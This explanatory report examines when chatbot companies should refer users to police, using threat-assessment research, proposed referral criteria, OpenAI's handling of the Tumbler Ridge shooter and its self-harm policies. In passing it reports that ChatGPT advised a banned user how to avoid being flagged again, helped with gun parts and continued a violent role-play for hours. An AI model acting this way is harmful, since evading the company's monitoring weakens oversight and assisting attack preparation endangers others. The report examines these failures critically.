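Kerere and colleagues found that the odds of an attack were about 12 to 13 times higher for substantive threats than for cases the assessment team judged to be no threat at all. Whether a substantive threat was serious or very serious made little difference. Race, poverty, special education and being in high school raised a student's odds by factors of only 1.2 to 1.8. A company that tried to predict violence from its users' backgrounds would therefore be relying on weak evidence, and it would report some groups more than others.

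Even among cases rated serious, about two-thirds were not followed by an attack. Some of those ratings may still have been right, because the teams also tried to prevent the violence and presumably sometimes succeeded.

Preparation doesn't always indicate a clear intention to attack either. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* examined the medical files of 77 adolescents who had threatened a school massacre. Twenty had made preparations, but the files recorded a clear intention in only 14 cases, so at least six had prepared without a clear intention on record. Joking explained only three of the threats. Many of the teenagers were in serious trouble but had not decided to kill anyone.

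### How far this carries over to chatbots

Telling ChatGPT about a plan may not count as leakage. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* uses "leakage" only for communication to a third party, and the broader term "leaking" for any sign of a plan or preoccupation that other people could observe in time to intervene. A chatbot user may not expect anyone to see the conversation. Still, the threat-assessment specialists Mother Jones interviewed see chatbots as a place where people now share violent thoughts and plans at length.

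This makes the 46.5% figure a poor guide to how many future attackers would reveal themselves to a chatbot. Two-thirds of the shooters who leaked did so in person, often to a partner or a coworker. Someone who wants another person to notice gains little by telling a chatbot, so the rate could be lower. It could also be higher, since someone who tells nobody may still want help with practical details. The U.S. Secret Service lists attackers who looked up things that people can now ask a chatbot, including expected attendance at events, police response times and whether car doors stop bullets. One checked whether anyone monitors Google searches.

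The false alarms will differ too. Schools deal with students who make threats to frighten others, get attention or enjoy the disruption. Such threats need an audience, so few people would make them to ChatGPT. Chatbot companies instead have to recognize role-play, crime fiction and users who type something outrageous to see how the model responds, which the school studies don't cover.

A school team can also talk to the student, call the parents and ask whether there is a gun in the house, while a reviewer has only the chats and the account. Mother Jones points out that the company probably knows nothing about the user beyond what they do on its platform, so it can't tell whether a claim about a weapon is true.

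Judging by the school figures, the screening example in the previous section probably overestimated human reviewers' accuracy. In that example, reviewers were 800 times as likely to keep a real case as a harmless one. In Florida, the odds of an attack were about 1 to 8 for all cases and about 1 to 2 for those the team judged substantive, a roughly fourfold increase. If chatbot reviewers did no better, only about 1 in 280 of the cases they kept would involve a real planner, instead of 42%.

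Four is probably too low, because someone at the school was already worried about most of these students, while much of what software flags is easy to dismiss at a glance. The school teams also prevented some of the attacks that would have confirmed their assessments. But the teams had training, a tested method and access to the student, so their results are no reason to think that a stranger reading a transcript could achieve anything close to 800.

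Schools also have more ways to respond to a threat than chatbot companies do. They can offer counseling, meet with parents or supervise the student more closely, and law enforcement acted in only 1% to 1.8% of school cases in the two large studies that measured this. A chatbot company can mostly just warn the user, ban them or alert someone they know. It may therefore be tempted to refer any case that seems too serious for a ban to the police, although schools handle nearly all of their serious cases without police involvement.

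### Eight criteria for a justified referral

Cheon and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to turn these conditions into a standard. They use contextual integrity, the theory of privacy norms behind their account of a referral's steps, to describe each flow of information by five features: its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves. Changing any of these creates a new flow, which needs its own justification.

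Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she could strangle her brother. She is the sender, the model is the recipient, and the information is about both her and her brother. She shares it on the condition that the company uses it to answer her. If the company sends the chat to the police, they become the recipient and may also get her name and account details. The condition for sharing is now that the chat meets the company's definition of dangerous. She did not agree to any of these changes when she complained about her brother.

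The theory needs a starting point, but people have not yet settled on norms for talking to a chatbot. Cheon and colleagues start from the position that a company should use conversations only to respond, and that anyone who wants to use them for something else has to justify it. They accept detection and review to prevent abuse, provided that the company discloses how these work. They acknowledge that their starting point is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect.

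Cheon and colleagues then look for settings that resemble a conversation with a chatbot. People confide in therapists, but therapists have a professional duty of confidentiality and chatbot companies don't. Email providers store private messages, but those are addressed to a person. Companies monitor social media posts, but users write those for others to read. Because private chats have no such audience, Cheon and colleagues borrow from the rules for therapy and private messages. A company that thought of chats as more like posts would arrive at a much looser standard.

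Most of the conditions come from three sets of US rules, which Cheon and colleagues use as comparisons without claiming that the rules bind AI companies. HIPAA, the health-privacy law, lets doctors and others disclose patient information to avert a serious and imminent threat. The Stored Communications Act, which covers providers such as email services, has an exception for emergencies involving death or serious physical injury. California has rules on when psychotherapists may break confidentiality and when they must protect a potential victim.

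They classify each criterion as required, presumptive or recommended. A referral is justified only if it meets every required criterion. It must also meet the presumptive criteria, unless the case fits a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. The recommended criteria give users extra protection, but a referral can be justified without them.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Strength | Where it comes from |
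|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | All three sets of rules |
| 2. Imminence | Harm that is about to happen | Presumptive | All three, in some form; the exception is the authors' own |
| 3. Identifiable target | A person, place or group visibly at risk | Presumptive | California only |
| 4. Judgment | A decision based on facts in the conversation, made by a human, using factors the company has published | Required | All three for the factual basis; the rest is the authors' own |
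| 5. Recipient | Only risks to others go to the police; self-harm goes elsewhere | Recommended | Partly HIPAA; the exclusion of self-harm is the authors' own |
| 6. Minimal information | The company says what kinds of information it sends and sends only what is necessary | Required | HIPAA and the Stored Communications Act |
| 7. Later use | The state separately controls punishment for the conversation itself | Recommended, for the state | A US rule on addiction-treatment records |
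| 8. Notice | The company publishes its rules and later tells the user about the referral | Required beforehand, recommended afterward | Partly HIPAA; telling the user unprompted is the authors' own |

In principle, a condition is stronger when more of the three sets of rules require it. All three include severity and a factual or good-faith basis, so these conditions are required. An identifiable target is presumptive because only California's rules include it.

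Imminence is an exception to the pattern. HIPAA and California's disclosure rule name it outright, and the Stored Communications Act requires an emergency that calls for disclosure without delay. Cheon and colleagues nevertheless make it presumptive rather than required, because they don't want to exclude a user who is visibly preparing an attack but hasn't set a date. They do require human review and the publication of decisive factors, although none of the three sets of rules contains them. Besides the case for human review described earlier, they argue that users should be able to foresee and contest the decision. These are good reasons, but they concern what companies ought to do, which the comparison with existing law doesn't settle.

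Of the demands made of them, companies are most likely to resist publishing the factors that decide whether they report a threat, since a careful attacker could read the list and leave those facts out. Cheon and colleagues ask companies to disclose only the kinds of fact that count, such as a target, a weapon or a date, not how the detection software works. An attacker that careful could already guess these. The list would be more useful to ordinary users, who currently can't know what might get them reported to the police.

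### Four difficult cases

Cheon and colleagues test the criteria on four imagined conversations. In one, a user vents his anger and writes that he wants to kill "them", but mentions no weapon, time or preparation. The researchers would not refer him to law enforcement, but might point him to counseling. They treat fiction and role-play the same way.

Fiction is the harder case. A thriller can contain a victim, a weapon and a date, so it may meet every factual condition for reporting. The decision then depends on whether the reviewer believes it is fiction, and an attacker can pretend to be a novelist. The rest of the conversation often helps, because a novelist is likely to have asked about dialogue or the next chapter and has little use for a living person's home address.

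A user who writes that he will attack a particular person tonight with a knife he already has is the clearest case for referral, because the harm is serious and imminent and the target is known. If a human reviewer finds the threat credible in context, Cheon and colleagues would have the company call the police and hand over only the threat and the details needed to identify the people involved. The review could come too late, since "tonight" may leave a few hours and the criteria include no deadline for opening the chat.

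Another user writes that he has bought a gun to carry out an attack but hasn't chosen a date or place. The threat is neither imminent nor aimed at an identifiable target. Cheon and colleagues would still permit a referral under their narrow exception if a person confirms from the context that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so.

The last user writes that he will harm his family and then kill himself. The company judges the danger to the family by the usual criteria, sends the police only what concerns that danger, and directs the user to crisis support for the suicide threat. This protects suicidal people from a police response to their own distress. It matters for more than a handful of cases, since 31% of the Finnish adolescents who threatened a massacre fantasized about killing others and then themselves.

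A user's risk of suicide and his threat to others are hard to separate once officers are on their way. A man who expects to die tonight may be more dangerous to his family, because the prospect of prison no longer deters him. Officers would also want to know that he is suicidal before they knock. The rule that a company should send only necessary information can accommodate this only if "necessary" includes facts about the user's state of mind that bear on the danger to others.

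### Preparation and prediction

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria so that a user no longer has to state a target, a means and a time. Cheon and colleagues worry that such flexibility can lead companies to report people for what they might do instead of for plans their conversations reveal. Their own exception for concrete preparation is open to the same objection. The user with the gun has named nobody and set no date, so a company that refers him is predicting what he will do.

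But every referral meant to prevent violence involves a prediction, including the one about the man with the knife. The evidence for those predictions differs. The user with the gun has said what he intends and described something he did to bring it about, so the reviewer can rely on the user's own statements. Suppose another user had bought a gun, lost his job and developed an interest in the Columbine shooting, but had not said that he would attack anyone. The reviewer would have to infer that from his resemblance to past attackers.

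Resembling past attackers is weak evidence that someone is dangerous, because many harmless people resemble them too. The U.S. Secret Service found that 93% of the attackers it studied had been through at least one significant stressor in the previous five years, such as divorce, the death of a relative or trouble at work. It studied no comparison group, but most people who divorce don't attack anybody. The Secret Service also warns against waiting for a specific threat, because attackers often leave out the time and place. But without a comparison group, its study can't show how many harmless people make equally vague threats.

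The exception therefore needs to require both stated intent and preparation, because intent alone would cover many people who are venting and preparation alone would cover gun owners. Requiring both means that some attackers will not be reported. Days after a 21-year-old bought a rifle in 2019, his mother called the police because she was worried about his age, maturity and inexperience with guns, according to lawyers for the family. She reported no threats, he owned the gun legally, and the officer took no further action. About six weeks after the purchase, he reportedly killed 23 people at a superstore. A chatbot company that knew only what his mother told the police could not have referred him under the exception.

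The exception is also hard to apply in practice, because the company has to predict whether there is "a realistic possibility" of the user carrying out the attack, often without being able to check the facts, such as whether the user really has a gun. The police can check, so a referral under the exception partly leaves them to establish whether there was anything to refer, and sometimes they will find that a teenager made the threat up.

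Ikner's conversations show how hard the line would be to apply. Before the shooting, according to Mother Jones, he had written about suicide, asked what happens to school shooters in court and asked when the student union would be busiest. The last question could be an early step in choosing a target, but a student who wanted to avoid crowds could also ask it. He did not state an intention to attack in any of those messages, as reported, so on a strict reading the exception would not cover him. A reviewer might still have considered the messages together and called the police, but that decision would have relied on the kind of inference that Cheon and colleagues want to keep out.

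## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's change of threshold

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had written to the chatbot about gun violence over several days. In February 2026, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI now describes looser criteria for referring users to the police and says it would refer the same account today.

### The ban, the second account and the attack

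OpenAI has said little about what the account contained. O'Leary reported no "credible and imminent planning" in her letter to Canada's AI minister and added that this was based on what staff could see at the time, but she did not describe the chats. In September 2026, Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* reported some of their contents, based on parts of the chat history and three unnamed sources. Van Rootselaar had discussed a mass shooting at a shopping mall. She later said that she had made a famous real mall the target and herself the attacker, but she also claimed that the scenario wasn't real.

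These chats seem to meet two of the five conditions that a referral threshold can include. The harm would have been severe, and a named mall is an identifiable target if a place counts as one. News reports about the first account's chats mention no date or practical preparation, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude that no attack was imminent. Credibility is harder to judge from outside because it depends on how she wrote about the mall over several days, and only fragments of the chats are public.

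OpenAI told Van Rootselaar about the ban by email, and she soon switched to a second account, where she told ChatGPT what had happened. It explained why such content would be flagged and, according to Mother Jones, advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. A ban can therefore backfire when the company tells nobody else, because it alerts users that they have been noticed and gives them a reason to be more careful.

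She used the second account for eight months to discuss guns, homemade explosives and suicide, and to ask for graphic stories about mass killings. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes a photo she uploaded in September 2025 of a large-capacity gun magazine she had made on a 3D printer. In December she asked for advice about making another rifle part. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings.

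OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it did not detect the attacker's second account. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then drove to the town's secondary school and killed five children and an educator before killing herself. OpenAI met British Columbia officials the next day. According to a provincial government statement quoted by The Post Millennial, it did not tell them that it might have evidence about the shooting. A day later it asked for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that also polices the town. CBC, cited by Mother Jones, also reported that the company first contacted the RCMP two days after the attack. OpenAI then gave the police information about both accounts.

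The public learned of the June ban eleven days after the shooting, from The Wall Street Journal.

### The dispute inside OpenAI

O'Leary said the decision not to call the police resulted from a human review. The Journal reported that the staff involved had disagreed with each other. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, a summary of the Journal's article, about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and thought the Canadian authorities should know. Others doubted that the case met the standard for involving the police, and the company's leaders decided not to report it.

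The two accounts are compatible, because a company can find that a case falls short of its threshold while some of its staff disagree. They differ in how they describe the decision. O’Leary mentioned only a review, whereas the Journal's sources described leaders turning down a request from worried employees. (Lawsuits over the shooting claim that public-relations officials overruled the investigators, which OpenAI denied in a statement to the US radio network NPR.)

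The employees who wanted to call the police were right to worry about Van Rootselaar, but this doesn't show that their judgment was better in general, since they may have been just as worried about other users who never hurt anyone.

That summer, staff from OpenAI's investigations, operations, product policy and legal teams met to review about ten such users' cases and decide what the company should refer. Mint, summarizing a later article in the Journal, reports that the investigators wanted to contact the authorities far more often than the usual 15 to 30 times a year. The lawyers, reportedly echoing Altman's view, argued for giving users more privacy. OpenAI has also argued that reporting too many people causes harm, for example when police arrive unannounced and frighten a young person and their family.

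Neither the investigators nor the lawyers could have had much evidence about how often they were right. OpenAI made at most about 30 referrals a year, so it had few outcomes to learn from, and it would normally learn that it had missed a dangerous user only if that person later attacked someone. The investigators had read the alarming chats and the lawyers could point to the harm a mistaken report can do, but neither group could tell from this how many such users go on to commit violence.

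Two school cases discussed at the time illustrate OpenAI's threshold for reporting users. The company had alerted the authorities to a student at a Tennessee high school whose chats suggested preparations for a school shooting. In the other case, a teenager in Texas came home from school and asked ChatGPT to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of his school and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours. OpenAI's leaders decided not to call the police, and the employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since.

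The Texas decision is defensible under the reported distinction between planning and fantasy. The teenager asked ChatGPT to fantasize with him, and Mint doesn't report him saying he would really do it. The exception that Cheon and colleagues propose for attacks without a date requires evidence of real intent as well as preparation. But the map of his own school and the photo of him with a gun gave the reviewers some evidence of a target and a weapon, and they are hard to explain as research for a story.

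The teenager has apparently not attacked anyone, but this does little to show whether OpenAI was right. Very few students went on to injure anyone seriously, even among those whose threats a school took seriously enough to assess, so a company could ignore a teenager who seemed dangerous and usually no attack would follow. He may also have needed help that a report could have brought him. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had few ways to get him that help without involving the police, as it did not introduce parental controls until that fall.

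Some threat-assessment professionals criticize how companies handle such cases. One, who works in US law enforcement, told Mother Jones that organizations worry about making a wrongful report and "talk themselves out of it", even after documenting their concern. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought that OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar to limit its own risk and leave her to use some other chatbot. Neither source took part in OpenAI's discussion, so these are opinions about its motives.

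### How the wording changed

OpenAI has published three descriptions of its referral threshold since the ban.

| Document | Test | What OpenAI does | Target, means and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post of August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "may refer" the case | Not mentioned |
| Letter of 26 February 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk" | Would refer the account it banned in June 2025 | The user may not have discussed them |
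| Notice of 28 April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | "we notify law enforcement" | The user may not have discussed them explicitly |

The most important change is in the last column. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible to allow for users who don't discuss a target, a means and a time. This suggests that reviewers had previously given a lot of weight to whether users discussed them, although the August post did not say that users had to. The change fits research on attackers, few of whom announce a time and place in advance.

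All three versions still require the danger to be imminent. If the user hasn't mentioned a date, the reviewer has to infer the timing from other signs, such as a recently bought weapon or a goodbye message. OpenAI has not published which signs it accepts. Both 2026 documents also allow for a "potential risk" of imminent violence. Because a risk is already only a possibility, the phrase could cover almost any alarming conversation if reviewers took it literally.

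The April notice also differs in two smaller ways, which may be deliberate or just loose drafting. It replaces "may refer" with "notify", which is a firmer commitment, and it drops "serious physical" before "harm". Read literally, the second change would extend referrals to lesser injuries or even financial harm. OpenAI probably did not intend that, because elsewhere in the notice it reserves in-depth investigation for cases with signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm".

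OpenAI probably already required a risk to be "credible" before 2026, although the word does not appear in the August test. According to Financial Express, a spokeswoman explaining why OpenAI had not reported Van Rootselaar gave the standard as a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm to others.

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account today is better evidence of the new threshold than any of the definitions. The attack came eight months after those chats. OpenAI may now see something in them that pointed to an attack within days or weeks, but it seems more likely that it has broadened "imminent" to include a danger with no known date. Based on what is public, the first account's contents might not even meet Cheon and colleagues' exception, since no report mentions concrete preparation. If so, OpenAI's current threshold is lower than the one these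 researchers consider justified.

O'Leary also wrote the letter knowing who the user was and what she had done. A fairer test would mix the June chats with those of other users banned for violent content, remove the names, and ask reviewers which users they would report under the new criteria. The criteria would seem well chosen if reviewers picked her and only a handful of others. If they also picked half of the rest, OpenAI would have found her only by reporting far more people. OpenAI has not said it has run such a test.

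OpenAI announced the looser criteria after the shooting, but it may have adopted them earlier. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun consulting mental-health, behavioral and law-enforcement experts on its criteria "several months ago" and had changed its referral protocol over the same period. If the new rules were already in force by the winter, they made no difference in Van Rootselaar's case, because OpenAI had closed her first case in June and didn't know about her second account. A lower threshold affects users whose cases are already closed only if the company reviews their chats again.

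### Demands from Canada and testimony in Britain

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to do that. He and other ministers had met its executives in Ottawa on 24 February and were frustrated that the company brought no action plan. In her letter two days later, O'Leary described the new criteria and promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks on the thresholds at which OpenAI's software flags violent activity.

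Solomon complained that the letter lacked "a detailed plan" for carrying out its promises, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He wanted to know how human review worked and whether the reviewers considered Canadian conditions. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national threshold at which every AI company would have to report users planning violence, with consequences for companies that failed to do so. He credited OpenAI with coming forward after the attack but called its earlier silence a "colossal, horrific mistake".

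In early March, Solomon told Altman that he wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon said Altman had told him the review was already under way, and that OpenAI declined to comment. This was the Canadian demand most likely to find another user like Van Rootselaar quickly, because it covered people whom OpenAI had flagged under the old rules. Its value would depend on how carefully staff reread the chats, and the number of flags could be enormous.

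Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to assess OpenAI's new protocols. By 10 April, the institute had access to all of them and was working on a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). This allowed outsiders to examine criteria that the company doesn't publish. To find out how well reviewers follow the protocols, the institute would also need a sample of real cases, including ones that OpenAI decided not to refer.

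Altman apologized to the town in a letter in late April, about ten weeks after the shooting. He wrote that an apology was "necessary to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" the community had suffered (Fortune, 2026). Eby agreed that it was necessary but called it "grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). O'Leary had explained the decision not to alert the police by citing the threshold in force at the time, whereas Altman said he was sorry that the company had not alerted them. Both positions make sense if reviewers applied the old threshold correctly but it was too high.

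The dispute resumed in September, when the contents of the two accounts became public. The federal government said the revelations raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, called for strict mandatory regulation to protect children (Global News, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*).

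OpenAI defended its handling of the case again in November 2026, at the Southport Inquiry in Britain. The public inquiry was set up after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, and its second stage covers people fixated on violence, including how they use AI. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, testified that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning in Van Rootselaar's chats. He said the referral process had improved since the Tumbler Ridge shooting and he expected it to improve further.

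HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news aggregator's summary of the hearing, also quotes Fishman indirectly as saying that experts on the legal team make these judgment calls. In its April notice, OpenAI mentioned only mental-health and behavioral experts as helping with difficult cases. If the summary is accurate, the department that reportedly argued against more referrals in the 2025 meeting still has a central role in deciding on them. But the summary puts the Tumbler Ridge shooting in the wrong month, so its paraphrase of Fishman may also be inexact.

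The inquiry also heard from Adam Hadley, who runs the research group Tech Against Terrorism. He warned about open-weight models, which people can download, run on their own computers and strip of their safeguards. No company sees those conversations, so no referral threshold applies to them. Even on ChatGPT, more than 9 million people use business plans that largely shield their chats from OpenAI. An AI-industry source told Mother Jones that the company probably can't see when someone on such an account starts writing about violence.

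### From 15 to 30 referrals a year to over 200 in a quarter

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, an annual rate of more than 800. That is about 27 to 53 times the rate the Journal reported for 2025, which was 15 to 30 a year.

Such a large increase is unlikely to come only from how referrals are counted, and the looser criteria probably explain part of it. Referrals would still be rare, since 800 a year among a billion users is about one for every 1.25 million people.

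But the earlier figure is an approximate number from people familiar with the company, while the later one is from OpenAI itself, and they may not count the same things. OpenAI could count a referral once per user or once per agency it contacts, and either figure might include cases like Ikner's, in which it gave the police information only after an attack. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that the company gave no comparison with an earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. HeadTopics describes all 200 as cases of credible and imminent attack planning, but one of the two examples OpenAI linked to was a cyberstalking case in Florida.

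Even if the counts are comparable, other things changed besides the threshold. ChatGPT gained users, and OpenAI worked on its detection software, so reviewers may have seen dangerous conversations more often. The review of old flags that Solomon requested could have added earlier cases. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that what triggers a referral can vary with each country's rules, so a worldwide total may combine several thresholds.

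Whether the new threshold works depends on how many of the 200 people OpenAI reported were dangerous and how many dangerous people it still missed. If 20 of the 200 would have gone on to attack someone, the police would have had a chance to stop 20 attacks but would also have investigated 180 harmless people. If the number were 160, they would have investigated only 40 harmless people. OpenAI's figure is consistent with either case, and it excludes any attackers OpenAI never reported.

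OpenAI says that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. The other example it linked to concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of telling ChatGPT over two months that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian government. He denies guilt through his lawyer. The referral may well have protected the boy, but OpenAI must have made it before the quarter in which it made the 200 referrals. The authorities had held the man for 54 days when they released him on 13 August, which puts his arrest around 20 June. Even without that discrepancy, two selected cases could not show how the other referrals turned out. OpenAI has promised a regular Community Safety Report from early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*), but it has not committed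 to publishing error rates.

### Could a referral in June 2025 have prevented the attack?

A call from OpenAI would not have been the first warning police received about Van Rootselaar, and the earlier ones had not led to lasting protection. Officers had visited her home several times over the years because of concerns about her mental health and had taken her for assessment under British Columbia's Mental Health Act more than once, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). They had also seized guns from the house a couple of years before the attack, then returned them after a successful court petition. In 2023, officers came after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms.

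A referral would still have told the police something important. News reports of their earlier visits mention mental illness, drugs and a fire, but no plan to shoot strangers. A report that someone with this history had written about attacking a real mall would have been far more alarming than the same chat from a user they knew nothing about. OpenAI's reviewers had only the chat, but the RCMP could have combined it with her record and looked at what she was posting online, where she had reportedly made a game that simulated a mass shooting. This is a strong reason to refer some cases that seem borderline from the chat alone, because the police may already have the information the provider lacks.

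The police could also have acted. Officers had used mental-health powers and seized guns before, and they would have had eight months to do so again. Much of the known preparation came after the ban. She showed ChatGPT the 3D-printed magazine in September. US prosecutors have charged James Cody Bryant, a Washington State resident, with conspiracy to commit murder for allegedly giving her advice and money during the six months before the shooting, which would mean this help also began after the ban. Bryant has pleaded not guilty. A police visit in June might have interrupted the plan before she had the equipment or the alleged accomplice.

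The same timing also makes it less certain that a visit would have worked. In June, officers might have found no weapon and a troubled teenager who said the chats were fiction. They had never seized either of the guns they believe she mainly used, and soon after the attack they did not know where the one used at the school had come from. If she got it after June, a search that month would have missed it, although a visit might have led her family or the police to watch her more closely. If it was already in the house, officers could have taken it. The RCMP was still withholding details about the guns in late September 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*. A coroner's inquest may eventually establish how and when she got the gun used at the school.

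Michael German, a former FBI agent who works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often responded badly to reports. Even when a warning leads to action, the action may not last, as the returned guns show. A referral would probably have made the attack less likely, since the police had relevant history, legal powers and plenty of time, but nobody can say by how much. Eby's early remark that OpenAI seemed to have had the opportunity to prevent the deaths assumes that the police would have succeeded where earlier interventions had not.

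OpenAI arguably had a better opportunity in the autumn. By then Van Rootselaar had uploaded a photo of a gun part with her name on it, physical evidence of preparation that was much harder to dismiss as a story. Together with the chats about the mall, the photo would have given the company a far stronger case for calling the police, perhaps even under the old threshold. But the chats were in an account that OpenAI had closed, and the photo was in one that it hadn't connected to her. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI has never explained why it failed to find the second account that summer, when its leaders were meeting to discuss violent users. More flexible referral criteria would not have helped, because no reviewer was looking at the account.

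## Handling users at risk of suicide or self-harm

The criteria that OpenAI loosened cover danger to other people. In August 2025, its policy was not to contact the police about users who might harm themselves. The only reason it gave was respect for privacy, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". But the post that gave this reason also said that OpenAI might report users who threaten other people, and their conversations are just as private.

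### Whether the exclusion still holds

OpenAI probably still does not refer adults' self-harm cases to the police. It wrote that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases, which left it free to change the policy, and its April 2026 notice on violence neither repeats nor withdraws that statement. In the notice, OpenAI says that it tells the police about risks to others, whereas ChatGPT gives suicidal users crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directs them to seek emergency help themselves.

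The number of referrals also suggests that OpenAI does not routinely report suicidal users to the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown of its 200 or more referrals between July and September 2026, so a few could have concerned suicide. But routine reporting would produce far more than the total of about 15 a week. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a review prepared for a workshop of AI companies and mental-health experts, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) knew of no company that was passing self-harm cases to the police early that year. However, their source for OpenAI was the company's own August 2025 post, so the review isn't independent confirmation.

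OpenAI announced a different rule for minors in September 2025. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. He wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) was less definite, saying that the company was still working out when and how to contact the police or other emergency services about a teenager. A help page, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, tells parents to call emergency services if their child is in immediate danger, but as of late October 2026 it did not mention OpenAI calling them itself. Either the company never put Altman's plan into effect or it hasn't told parents about it on the page where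 they would look.

Altman wrote that OpenAI would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and, when in doubt, treat them as minors. An adult mistaken for a teenager might then lose the protection from a police referral. OpenAI may also have no way to contact the parents of a teenager whose account isn't linked to theirs, so it could call the authorities first.

### Crisis resources in the chat

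OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the user's feelings and suggest help. It refers people in the US to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, people in the UK to Samaritans, and people elsewhere to an online directory of helplines. These referrals require no enrollment or human review, and nobody else learns what the user wrote, but they only help if the user contacts the service.

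Calling a hotline can still lead to a police visit. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that hotline staff sometimes call law enforcement when they think a caller is in imminent danger. OpenAI's policy therefore doesn't keep the police out entirely, but it leaves the decision to someone who has spoken to the person rather than a reviewer who has only read a transcript.

ChatGPT also fails to suggest help in some conversations that call for it. *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* (Raj) reports more results from the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, which included 201 prompts that clinical experts thought required crisis resources. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 to 23% afterward. The share that offered any medical resource fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. OpenAI complained that parental controls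 may not have been active during the tests, which could explain missing alerts but doesn't obviously explain missing hotline numbers.

Even when ChatGPT gives the number, that may not be enough. In what clinicians call a "warm handoff," one provider connects a patient directly to the next. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, research has found this significantly more effective than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that chatbots designed to avoid liability by refusing to engage with people in crisis miss a chance to help them. Several of the paper's authors work or have worked at Microsoft.

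In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user was fixating on violence. But ending a chat with a suicidal user could leave that person alone during a crisis, and Saltz and Leibowicz warn that this may itself be harmful.

### Notices to parents

A week after the August post, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised to notify parents if their teenager seemed to be in acute distress, and the company launched these notices at the end of September. Either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts, and the other has to accept it. If software then flags signs of self-harm and trained reviewers find a serious concern, the parent gets a short description of the concern and perhaps some advice, but no part of the chat.

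OpenAI accepted that some notices would be false alarms and said it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent. It has since allowed reviewers to alert parents to signs of disordered eating as well, and it now also notifies parents if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. The deactivation notice may not involve the same review.

A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. The parent is told, but no longer receives safety notices. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers whose parents never linked an account get the other teen protections without any notices. The system therefore works best in families where the parents are already involved and the teenager is willing to accept the link, but some of the teenagers at greatest risk presumably live in other families.

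Linking accounts doesn't guarantee a prompt notice either. Raj reports that the Youth AI Safety Institute received four notices over several weeks of mental-health tests, three about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Some came hours or days after the first serious disclosure. OpenAI said notices take about three hours to start working after accounts are linked, but that can't explain a delay of days.

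California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, in September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. Its requirements include crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI endorsed the bill.

### Trusted Contact

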